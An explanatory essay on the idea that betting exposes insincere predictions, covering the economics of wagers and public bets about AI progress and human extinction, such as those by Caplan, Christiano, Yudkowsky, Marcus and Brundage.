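# "A bet is a tax on bullshit": public betting on claims about AI

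## What does "a bet is a tax on bullshit" claim, and when is it true?

"A bet is a tax on bullshit" is a maxim about how to tell sincere predictions from empty ones. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, used it as the title of a November 2012 post on the blog Marginal Revolution that defended the election forecaster Nate Silver. Commentators can sound certain about the future and lose nothing when they turn out to be wrong. A stake means they lose something, whether money, a donation or reputation. Supporters of the maxim conclude that people who make confident predictions should be ready to bet on them. They now press that norm on people who forecast rapid progress in artificial intelligence, or its failure, and even on people who fear human extinction, a special case because anyone who bet on extinction could never collect.

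Odds are the ratio of what a bettor risks to what the bettor can win. Someone who risks $4 to win $1 breaks even by winning four times in five, so the bet's implied probability is 4/(4+1), or 80%. A person who takes the bet purely for the money must think the event is at least 80% likely.

### Silver's offer

In the last days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, Nate Silver's model, which ran on the New York Times website, made Barack Obama a clear favourite over Mitt Romney. Joe Scarborough, a television host and former Republican congressman, said anyone who didn't think the race was a toss-up was an ideologue and a joke. Silver replied on Twitter, "If you think it's a toss-up, let's bet" (Rieder 2012, *Score This One for Nate Silver*). He offered to bet on Obama, with the loser giving $1,000 to the American Red Cross. At the time, his model put Obama's chances at about 80%.

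Scarborough did not take the bet, and Obama won the election. According to HuffPost (2012), Scarborough proposed that both men donate whatever the result, and Silver responded by doubling the stake. Silver did give money, but accounts differ on how much. It was $1,000 according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Silver mettle*, and $2,538, paid before the result was known, according to Money Talks News' *Is the Election Already Decided?*

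The stakes in the original offer were equal, so the implied probability was 50%. The bet was fair if the race was a toss-up, as Scarborough claimed, so it was a good test of his claim. It was a poor test of Silver's 80% estimate because anyone who thought Obama even slightly favoured could have made the same offer. To back the 80%, Silver would have had to offer about $4 against $1.

Margaret Sullivan, the newspaper's public editor, had a different objection. She thought the offer was inappropriate for a Times journalist and would help critics who wanted to paint Silver as a partisan. Tabarrok took her worry to be that a bettor acquires an interest in who wins, and replied that a well-designed bet has the opposite effect. At the odds implied by the model, then between 3 and 4 to 1, Silver should have been willing to bet for or against Obama, and a coin toss could decide which. Tabarrok also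 proposed that the Times hold back part of Silver's salary, bet it at the model's odds on a randomly chosen side, and tell Silver which side only after the election.

Newsrooms have not followed the advice. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, has barred its staff from betting on news events in prediction markets (exchanges where people trade contracts on future events), and its standards editor quotes a New York Times memo with the same prohibition. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes death threats from bettors who wanted a report about a missile impact in Israel rewritten. A blind bet would keep a forecaster from caring who wins, but it would not stop other people with money on the outcome from pressuring the person reporting it.

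### What a bet can signal

Tabarrok did not define bullshit, but the standard account comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt described it as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike lying, which is an attempt to lead others away from what the speaker believes is true.

The economic half of the maxim rests on costly signaling, in which an act shows what someone believes because it would cost more to a person who did not believe it. Suppose two pundits both announce that a candidate has an 80% chance of winning, and someone offers each of them a $1,000 bet on that candidate at even money. One pundit believes the forecast and expects to gain $600. The other privately thinks the chance is 30% and expects to lose $400. If only the first accepts, the audience learns something about the pundits' beliefs that it could not have learned from their announcements.

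A bet affects Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter differently. The liar can work out the expected loss and will decline. The bullshitter hasn't considered how probable the claim is, and the main effect of a challenge may be to make them do so. Someone who sincerely believes a false claim will happily accept the bet and pay in full. Strictly, then, a bet taxes error, and willingness to bet is evidence that someone believes a claim, not that it is true. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, gave the example of one engineer who sketches an electronic circuit and bets that it works, and another who supplies a competent analysis. The bet shows at most that the first engineer is confident, and a customer who doesn't know that engineer's record should prefer the analysis.

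The idea is much older than Tabarrok's wording. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, called betting the usual touchstone of whether someone firmly believes what he asserts, and observed that a man may be willing to stake one ducat but not ten. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over ten years. They fell, and Ehrlich paid. Hanson later proposed betting markets on scientific questions in *Could Gambling Save Science?*, and Tabarrok, on Marginal Revolution (2009), cited it as a key paper. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson and Tabarrok at George Mason, turned the idea into a code of conduct. On Econlib (2009), he hoped that people who refuse to bet would one day be despised more than people who bet and lose. His later "Bettor's Oath", also on Econlib, includes a promise not to shame the loser.

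### Who picks the side?

Tabarrok's two proposals, an open bet and a blind one, create quite different incentives. Some arithmetic shows this, though Tabarrok did not set it out. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A forecaster believes the probability is *q* = 0.60 but announces *p* = 0.75, and must then trade one contract at $0.75. Someone else decides whether the forecaster buys or sells.

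Suppose that person is an opponent who also believes the probability is 60%, and so sells the contract. The forecaster pays $0.75 for something they believe is worth $0.60, and expects to lose $0.15. This expected loss is the tax in its simplest form, and it equals the size of the exaggeration.

Whether exaggeration loses money depends on the opponent, however. An opponent who believes 90% will want to buy at $0.75, and the forecaster, who values the bet at $0.60, expects to gain $0.15 from the exaggeration. A lukewarm member of a community of enthusiasts can therefore overstate the case without expecting to lose money in bets with fellow members. The bet taxes exaggeration only when the opponent is a sceptic, and even then it does not guarantee candour. A forecaster who believes 60% and knows that the opponent believes 30% can understate that belief as 45%, buy at $0.45, and expect to gain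 $0.15.

Now let a coin pick the side, as Tabarrok suggested. Half the time the forecaster buys and expects to lose $0.15, and half the time the forecaster sells and expects to gain $0.15. The expected loss is zero, and it would be zero for any announcement whatever. What does change is the risk. Since the average result is zero, the variance (the average squared gain or loss) is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

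which can be rewritten as *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The second term is the squared exaggeration, so the variance is lowest when *p* = *q*.

The same expression is the forecaster's expected Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The results for a forecaster who believes 60% are as follows.

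| Announced probability | Expected loss if an opponent who believes 60% picks the side | Expected loss if a coin picks | Variance if a coin picks (also the expected Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.00 | $0.00 | 0.2400 |
| 75% | $0.15 | $0.00 | 0.2625 |
| 90% | $0.30 | $0.00 | 0.3300 |

The blind bet thus rewards honesty only in someone who dislikes risk. A forecaster indifferent to risk can announce anything, and one who enjoys risk does best by exaggerating. The reward is also tiny for ordinary stakes. For a forecaster with $100,000 in wealth and logarithmic utility (a common assumption under which an extra dollar matters less the richer one is), announcing 75% instead of 60% on a contract scaled up to $1,000 costs the equivalent of about 11 cents in added risk. The same exaggeration costs $150 against the opponent who believes 60%.

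Tabarrok was right that a blind bet removes any interest in who wins. But it gives the forecaster only a weak interest in accuracy, though he claimed it leaves them "very interested in the accuracy of the forecast". An employer who wanted the forecaster to care about accuracy could instead dock their pay in proportion to their Brier score. At $1,000 per point, the exaggeration would cost the forecaster $22.50 on average, whatever their attitude to risk.

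### A tax on ideas?

Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, has been the most persistent critic of the betting norm. In March 2009, before the Silver affair, he worried that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan (2009) first answered that it would be a tax on false ideas, then conceded that it might also tax thinking out loud. He settled on the narrower claim that it taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when others offer constructive criticism.

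The political scientist Henry Farrell explained in *Cheap Talk* (2009) why a concession like this is needed. He pointed out that commentators act politically when they urge policies on the public, including wars, and should answer for their mistakes. They also offer unfamiliar ways of looking at things, which may be worth having even if they are wrong most of the time. Farrell did not know how to balance holding commentators accountable with leaving room for such ideas.

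Much of the difficulty goes away if the parties can choose the odds. A researcher who gives an unorthodox idea a 10% chance would expect to lose 80 cents on every dollar bet at even money, but would break even on average by risking $1 to win $9. To get those odds, the researcher only has to state the 10%. A betting norm would then tax the habit of presenting a 10% idea as a near-certainty. But people who challenge each other in public tend to default to even money, and a norm of accepting such challenges would discourage improbable ideas, including the few that would matter most if true.

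The terms of a bet can also miss the claim in dispute. In 2009 the economist Greg Mankiw offered to bet Paul Krugman on the Obama administration's growth forecast, and Krugman did not respond. Caplan held this against Krugman. The economist Barkley Rosser, commenting on Caplan's post, thought the bet was a distraction. In his view the quarrel was about whether the fiscal stimulus would work, and growth could fall a little short of the official forecast even if it did. Other commenters replied that Mankiw and Krugman had been arguing about that very forecast, and that haggling over terms would have shown where they disagreed. The negotiation is often more informative than the payout, but a challenger who picks a convenient measure can win without testing the other person's claim.

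### Portfolios and hedges

Cowen's other main objection was that people's investments are already their real bets, and that a $100 wager is trivial by comparison. Caplan answered that a portfolio combines too many bets. Someone who owns an index fund is betting on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and several other things at once, and only to the extent that they affect share prices. Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), added that there are far more possible futures than assets to buy, and that most people have many beliefs but no portfolio.

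Caplan and Tabarrok seem to be right on this point, since a pension statement doesn't show what a person thinks about election polling. But a bet may not reveal the bettor's beliefs either, because its risk depends on what else the bettor owns, as the economist Noah Smith argued in May 2013 in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*. A homeowner who pays $500 for $200,000 of fire insurance has in effect bet on a fire at an implied probability of 0.25%, but may think the true chance is 0.1%. The insurance is still worth buying because it pays out when the owner most needs the money. Likewise, a person who would lose their job if some event occurred might bet on the event while thinking it unlikely.

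Smith had made bets with two people, each convinced that Smith was being foolish, and had arranged the positions so as not to lose either way. Tabarrok accepted this example but doubted that it was typical, since many personal bets have no counterpart in any market. He had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, which no one can hedge. Dourado reported in *Some points on betting* that everyone in the debate by then accepted that a single bet need not reflect the bettor's belief if it is cleverly hedged.

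They still disagreed about how ordinary people behave. In Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan argued that people keep their decisions in separate mental compartments, so a bet on inflation reveals their view of inflation even if their savings never do. Cowen countered that if people hardly ever adjust their portfolios, they must be nearly indifferent across a wide range of portfolios, so a small bet that stays within that range need not be sincere either. He considered such bets "akin to sports loyalties". He also noted that in Caplan's own best-known theory, people become more rational as the stakes rise, which is hard to reconcile with trusting small bets.

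The size of the stake matters, and so does the audience. *Should you announce your bets publicly?*, a forum post, discusses a person who agrees to buy one bitcoin for $1 million in 90 days to bet that the price will go higher. A bettor who expected that and wanted the profit would buy bitcoin at the market price. The extra cost makes sense as spending on publicity, and the bet is then evidence of how much the bettor wants attention for the claim, not necessarily of how much they believe it. When a tenured professor stakes only $100, the money hardly matters and the visible penalty for losing is embarrassment. If such a bet works, it is because it is public and its terms are clear.

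### Why an honest person might decline

The no-trade argument gives economists a more basic reason to doubt that sincere people will always bet. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published a classic version in 1982. Suppose traders start from the same prior beliefs, dislike risk, and have already shared out their risks efficiently. One of them then receives private information and offers a bet. The others should take the offer as a sign that this trader knows something they don't, which makes the bet unattractive. If everyone reasons this way, and knows that the others do, private information alone produces no bets.

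For example, suppose a person thinks an event is 60% likely, and a stranger offers even money against it. At 60%, taking the bet has an expected profit of 20 cents per dollar staked. But suppose such strangers make this offer 90% of the time when the event is not going to happen, and only 45% of the time when it is. By Bayes' rule (the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence), the offer itself lowers the probability from 60% to about 43%. The person would now lose money on average by taking the bet, so they can decline it even though they sincerely believed 60% before the offer.

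In an exchange that Carden (2013) recorded, Caplan complained that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth". On the no-trade view, right people should be hard to recruit too. People still bet because they start from different priors, enjoy betting, want to hedge, or rate their own judgement above their opponent's. The last reason is common enough to keep people betting, but it means that those who accept bets tend to be more overconfident than others who hold the same belief. Cowen saw a related drawback for the person offering a bet, since the offer may suggest that their case rests on private information and that the public evidence is not enough.

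### Do stakes change what people say?

Tabarrok's 2013 defence shifted the emphasis from what bets reveal to what they prevent. A tax reduces the supply of the thing taxed, and the prospect of a bet should likewise make people more careful and precise before they speak. He asserted that even small bets have this effect, but cited no study.

The closest experimental evidence concerns political facts. American survey respondents often give answers that flatter their own party. For instance, Republicans have been more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton. John Bullock and colleagues, in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), tested how much of this difference reflects what people actually believe, rather than a wish to support their party. In their first experiment, they asked everyone the same factual questions but told a randomly chosen group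 that correct answers would improve their chances of winning a gift certificate. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 55% smaller in that group. In a second experiment, small cash payments for correct answers cut the gap by about 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

The "don't know" result bears most directly on Tabarrok's maxim. Many respondents had evidently been giving partisan answers to a question on which they had no real view, which is close to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, and a trivial sum was enough to stop much of it. The result is harder to apply to pundits, because the respondents answered in private, about matters already settled, and risked nothing of their own. A commentator who makes a living from bold predictions has an audience to keep, and may lose more by making a dull forecast than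 by losing a bet.

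## What have public bets on AI progress shown?

In three public disputes about AI from 2021 to 2023, the person who expected faster progress has won or is very likely to win. The bets were on benchmark scores, exam marks and a mathematics contest. The arguments behind them were mostly about larger questions, such as how soon AI would transform the economy or become dangerous, and the results are much weaker evidence on those questions.

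### Benchmarks, exams and an olympiad

A forum post in April 2022 gave AI systems a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, thought this was overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen. Takers could bet at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or give the pair 3-to-1 odds with a deadline of 1 January 2030. The milestones included a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge), a $1 billion training run, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away.

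Two people accepted, and one of them staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett wrote in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, two years before the earlier deadline.

Commenters had complained from the start that the odds did not match the disagreement. To accept the 2030 version, a person had to be 75% confident that at least two milestones would be met, but the forum post had put the chance of its own scenario at only 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu needed just 25% confidence, so they could have offered that bet while expecting to lose it. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, and that anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should find them far more likely. This defence is reasonable, but it limits what the loss shows, because Barnett could lose the bet and still believe there was a huge gap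 between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He later commented that the bet was a bad one even for someone who expected slow progress, because a model can score 25% on MMLU by guessing and the trend was already pointing well past 80%.

Barnett did change his mind about the pace of progress, and by January 2023 he was betting on the other side. His opponent was Bryan Caplan, who had given ChatGPT a D on his labour economics midterm and thought that new technologies fall short of their promise at least 95% of the time. Caplan's *AI Bet!* sets out the terms. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A on at least five, and otherwise loses the $500 he paid in advance. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, who may throw out a flawed exam.

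Three months later OpenAI released GPT-4, and a reader gave it the same midterm. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, and would have placed fourth in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that "Base rates have clearly failed me". He had expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of five or more As in six exams is 7/64, or about 11%, so his forecast implied an almost 90% chance of winning a bet he made at even money. After the A he put his chance of winning at 10–15%, "via luck", which is close to the chance his earlier forecast had implied for Barnett.

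Caplan did not concede. He checked whether the model had simply seen his answers, which he had posted online, by giving it an exam for a new course. It got the highest mark in the class, Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. The episode is a good example of why betting is useful, though the money had little to do with it. Caplan had publicly committed himself to a precise claim, so he could not easily pretend he had expected the result. But his original complaint was that enthusiasm for AI resembled "a mass hysteria", and a midterm is a narrow test of that. One of his readers pointed out at the time that passing exams has little economic value except to students who want to cheat.

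Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, staked only their credibility. In November 2021 they compared forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. According to Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave AI an 8% chance of a gold-medal performance at one or more of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at one of them. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more, and Christiano later treated this as exactly 16%.

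Christiano measured the stakes in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would outscore him by log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, having given that outcome 16% to Christiano's 8%. If none did, Christiano's 92% would beat Yudkowsky's 84% by only log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two equally could trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Christiano came to think this was too big a change to recommend, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

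In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores. DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Neither company's system solved the sixth and hardest problem, so his other forecast held up. The IMO Grand Challenge, the competition on which Christiano and Yudkowsky had based their question, required the AI to be open source. Yudkowsky had called that requirement a foolish obstacle and said his forecast was about whether the capability existed. If they had kept the requirement, Christiano would have won, because both companies' systems were proprietary.

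Yudkowsky won despite giving the gold medal only a 16% chance, so neither of them expected it. Still, Christiano had published in advance how a gold medal would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Publishing such numbers in advance is one answer to the question of how to turn winning a bet into other people changing their minds, which came up in a $500 bet on the same contest, described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Christiano also warned that the result would reveal little about his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky, such as whether AI progress is usually gradual. They had looked for a bet on those but found none that would be settled in time. When the result came in, one reader of the post admitted to having lost track of what the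 two disagreed about.

### Offers that Elon Musk ignored

No one has accepted the sceptics' best-known challenges. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, offered to bet $100,000 against it. Marcus proposed five tests in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*: explain what is happening in a film, do the same for a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI passed any three in 2029. Two years later, Marcus specified that a single system had to pass them. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and within days of the offer other supporters raised the pool to $500,000.

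In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounted in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and Marcus offered another $1 million bet. Musk didn't reply to any of these offers.

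Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, argued that Musk should either take the bet, if he believed what he said, or admit that he was voicing hunches. They also called the sum "chump change" for him, which undercuts the argument. To someone with $200 billion, $500,000 is the same share of wealth as 50 cents is to someone with $200,000, and even $10 million is equivalent to just $10. Even if Musk was sure of AGI by 2029, he had almost nothing to gain by accepting, and he would have given a critic a great deal of attention. Marcus benefited whether or not Musk answered, since his post had nearly 10,000 views within hours and news coverage followed.

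Another problem with the 2024 offer was that Marcus, as he noted in a follow-up, could win by finding just one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. He wrote that he would not have taken the bet either if he were Musk. Musk's silence is therefore weak evidence about his beliefs. At most it suggests that he did not want to defend the literal wording of his prediction.

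Although Musk refused the bet, his prediction could still be checked because it had a date. The end of 2025 passed without AI that was smarter than any human, and AI Forecast Ledger lists the forecast as missed. Marcus would have won if Musk had accepted. The sceptics did badly in the settled bets, but this case shows that people who expect fast progress have also made predictions that failed.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

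Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to bet with Marcus. The two published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage risks $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, and wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The loser's money goes to a charity the winner chooses.

Brundage needs a chance of winning above 20/22, or about 91%, to come out ahead on average. Marcus needs only a 9% chance that AI will fall short. The bet would suit him whether he is nearly certain of winning or thinks he will probably lose. The two added a note advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

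Both men have also pledged to donate their own sums whatever happens, so the winner only decides where all $22,000 goes. This makes the stakes smaller than they look. If Brundage thinks that a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own, losing would cost him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning would gain him the equivalent of $400. He would still break even with a 91% chance of winning, but with a fifth as much at stake. The main risk for him is to his reputation as a forecaster.

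An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into computer-checkable form. If the tasks were equally hard and independent of one another, Brundage would need to be about 89% confident in each to be 91% confident that AI will do at least eight of the ten. The bar is still very high even though the tasks are not independent, since one general advance could bring several of them within reach.

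On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Within a week, that was hard to defend for mathematics. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). An unreleased model found the proof, and the publicly available GPT-6 Astra converted it into checkable form, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

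This is strong evidence that AI can do the proof-conversion task, or soon will. Marcus and Brundage had already made the task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI now has to convert only proofs that rest on results already in formal libraries, and it passes if it gets all 20 papers right. That is still demanding, because a system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% would do so 82% of the time.

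The same proof might count as a Nobel-calibre discovery. The judges would have to decide whether a theorem is "paradigm-shifting" science and whether the AI found it with little or no human involvement. The second question is contentious. Live Science also reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

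There is also some evidence on video games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. These environments are much simpler than most commercial games, but they test a skill close to the one Marcus and Brundage described.

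Benchmarks are little help for the other tasks. OpenAI reports a score of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, but we can't infer from that whether a model can write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Marcus's main complaint in September was that AI still makes things up, which matters for the films, obituaries and legal briefs because the terms forbid invention. But the two men set no sample size for any of these, and a judge might find no invented cases in five briefs but several in five hundred.

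If the judges give Brundage the games, the proofs and the discovery, he still needs five of the remaining seven tasks, which include the Pulitzer-calibre books and the Oscar-calibre screenplays. If AI fails at both of those, it has to succeed at the other five. So Marcus could easily be right about who will win, even though his count was too low.

The bettors will choose the judges together, and the judges will have wide discretion. They can take months to decide, and they are supposed to consider whether each task was feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Brundage can therefore win a task that nobody has attempted. The judges must also decide how far different systems may share the work, since the terms rule out ten separate systems but allow some tailoring. They will have to rule on cases like OpenAI's use of one model to find the Navier–Stokes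 proof and another to check it.

### When a bettor is also the judge

Bettors can avoid most of this by relying on published figures, which anyone can check. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one forum user staked $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026 against another's $25,000. They defined a crash as at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which the chipmaker Nvidia earned less than $8.5 billion from data centres. However, AI companies could lose most of their stock-market value without meeting this definition, and the bettors acknowledged that good criteria were hard to find.

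Caplan made a much broader bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, two organisations that advise donors or make grants. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the world economy but is unsure whether the result will be wonderful or terrible. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Their bet was much closer to Caplan's underlying disagreement with Barnett than the bet on midterms was.

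Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, the world's real output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if he has a one-in-six chance of winning, so he may well expect neither outcome to happen. Growth of 3% a year would multiply output by about 1.8 over twenty years, and quadrupling it would take about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky reckons that his side would have lost over every previous twenty-year period.

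Official statistics might miss the changes Karnofsky has in mind, such as autonomous AI systems building things in outer space that no human buys. He and Caplan therefore agreed to go by what output "conceptually" was, with Caplan as the judge. Karnofsky has some protection, because he wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that output crossed either threshold. Caplan also named three backup judges, starting with Tabarrok, in case one of the bettors dies or becomes incapacitated. If that happens, no money will change hands, but the bet will still have an official winner.

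The terms also do not require AI to be the cause. If a nuclear war halved world output, Karnofsky would win, though the war would be no evidence for his view of AI. And if AI raised output to 3.9 times its 2024 level, Caplan could win even though the bet was about whether AI would do anything dramatic. His discretion over what counts as output might settle a close case like that, and he would have $5,000 and his reputation at stake in his own decision. Karnofsky can take some reassurance from Caplan's grading of GPT-4's midterm, which Caplan gave an A that will probably cost him $500.

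## Can a bet on human extinction show what anyone believes?

A pessimist who is right about human extinction can't collect on an ordinary bet, so refusing one shows nothing about what the pessimist believes. Caplan's solution is a prepaid bet, in which the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum if people are still around on the agreed date. A pessimist who is right will have had the money to spend. But a loan also provides money now in return for a larger repayment later, so accepting the bet may show only that the pessimist wants to borrow.

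### Three prepaid bets

In January 2017 Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms Caplan published, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He would happily have bet against extinction from any cause at the same odds, since he couldn't collect if humans were extinct.

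Yudkowsky suggested the bet half-jokingly. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky wanted to exploit both records by getting Caplan to bet that the world would survive. In a comment on Caplan's post, he warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

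Greg Colbourn, an investor, thought AGI was at most five years away and would bring a 90% chance of doom. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms of his bet with Vasco Grilo. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice. Grilo had come to think animal welfare was a better cause than AI safety, and he saw the bet as a way to give more to it later.

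Colbourn then accepted Caplan's terms too. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying him $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

At first sight, the terms imply a minimum belief in extinction. Suppose the pessimist receives *X* now and will owe *kX* after *T* years. If savings earn a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of *r*, the pessimist could cover the debt by setting aside *kX*/(1 + *r*)ᵀ today. But with a probability *p* of extinction, there is only a 1 − *p* chance of having to pay. The expected cost is less than the *X* received if

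*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)ᵀ/*k*

The last column of the table gives this threshold for a real interest rate of 2%.

| Bet | Paid first | Owed if humanity survives | Deadline | Real interest rate implied by repayment | Apparent break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 21% | 46% |
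| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | About 20% | 46% |

Colbourn put the chance of extinction before the end of 2027 at a little under 50%, so by this calculation his bet with Grilo was close to fair. But the calculation is misleading because it leaves out the other ways he could have raised the money.

### Why not get a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Caplan's 2017 post, asked how the bet differed from any other loan. Other loans would also go unpaid if humanity died out. Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at a real interest rate of 3%. He would owe the bank about $147 in 2030, in the same circumstances in which he would owe Caplan $200. The bank loan would be the better deal whether he thinks the chance of extinction is 1% or 99%. At 7%, he would owe the bank about $241, and Caplan's offer would be better, again whatever he believes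 about extinction.

The probability of extinction doesn't affect the optimist's decision either. If Caplan had invested his $100 at 2%, he would have about $129 in 2030 if humanity survived. If it didn't, the investment would be as worthless as Yudkowsky's debt. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction over the next decade at one in ten million, but he didn't need that figure to decide whether to bet. He assumed that shares would earn 5% a year after inflation, growing by a factor of 1.20 before Colbourn's payment was due. The bet promised a factor of 2, so it was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the promised sum, and that threshold would have been the same if he had privately shared Colbourn's fears.

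Caplan saw this from the start. He described his bet with Yudkowsky as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

The argument is weaker for someone who can't get a cheaper loan. Accepting the bet then shows that they prefer money now to more than twice as much later. Fear of extinction could explain that preference, but plenty of people who don't fear extinction borrow on credit cards at 20%. Colbourn told readers of Grilo's post that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, though he worried that the rate might go above 15%. On a loan of €10,000, he would owe about €14,200 by the end of 2027 at 10%, or €16,700 at 15%. Both amounts are less than the €20,000 plus inflation that he promised Grilo.

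Colbourn also preferred the bet to a loan because he mainly wanted to show that he was serious about AI risk, and a loan wouldn't have impressed anyone. He thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. The extra cost of the bet paid for publicity, much like the premium in the million-dollar bitcoin bet. His willingness to pay it is some evidence that he is sincere, because he had little else to gain, but we can't tell from the odds what probability he has in mind.

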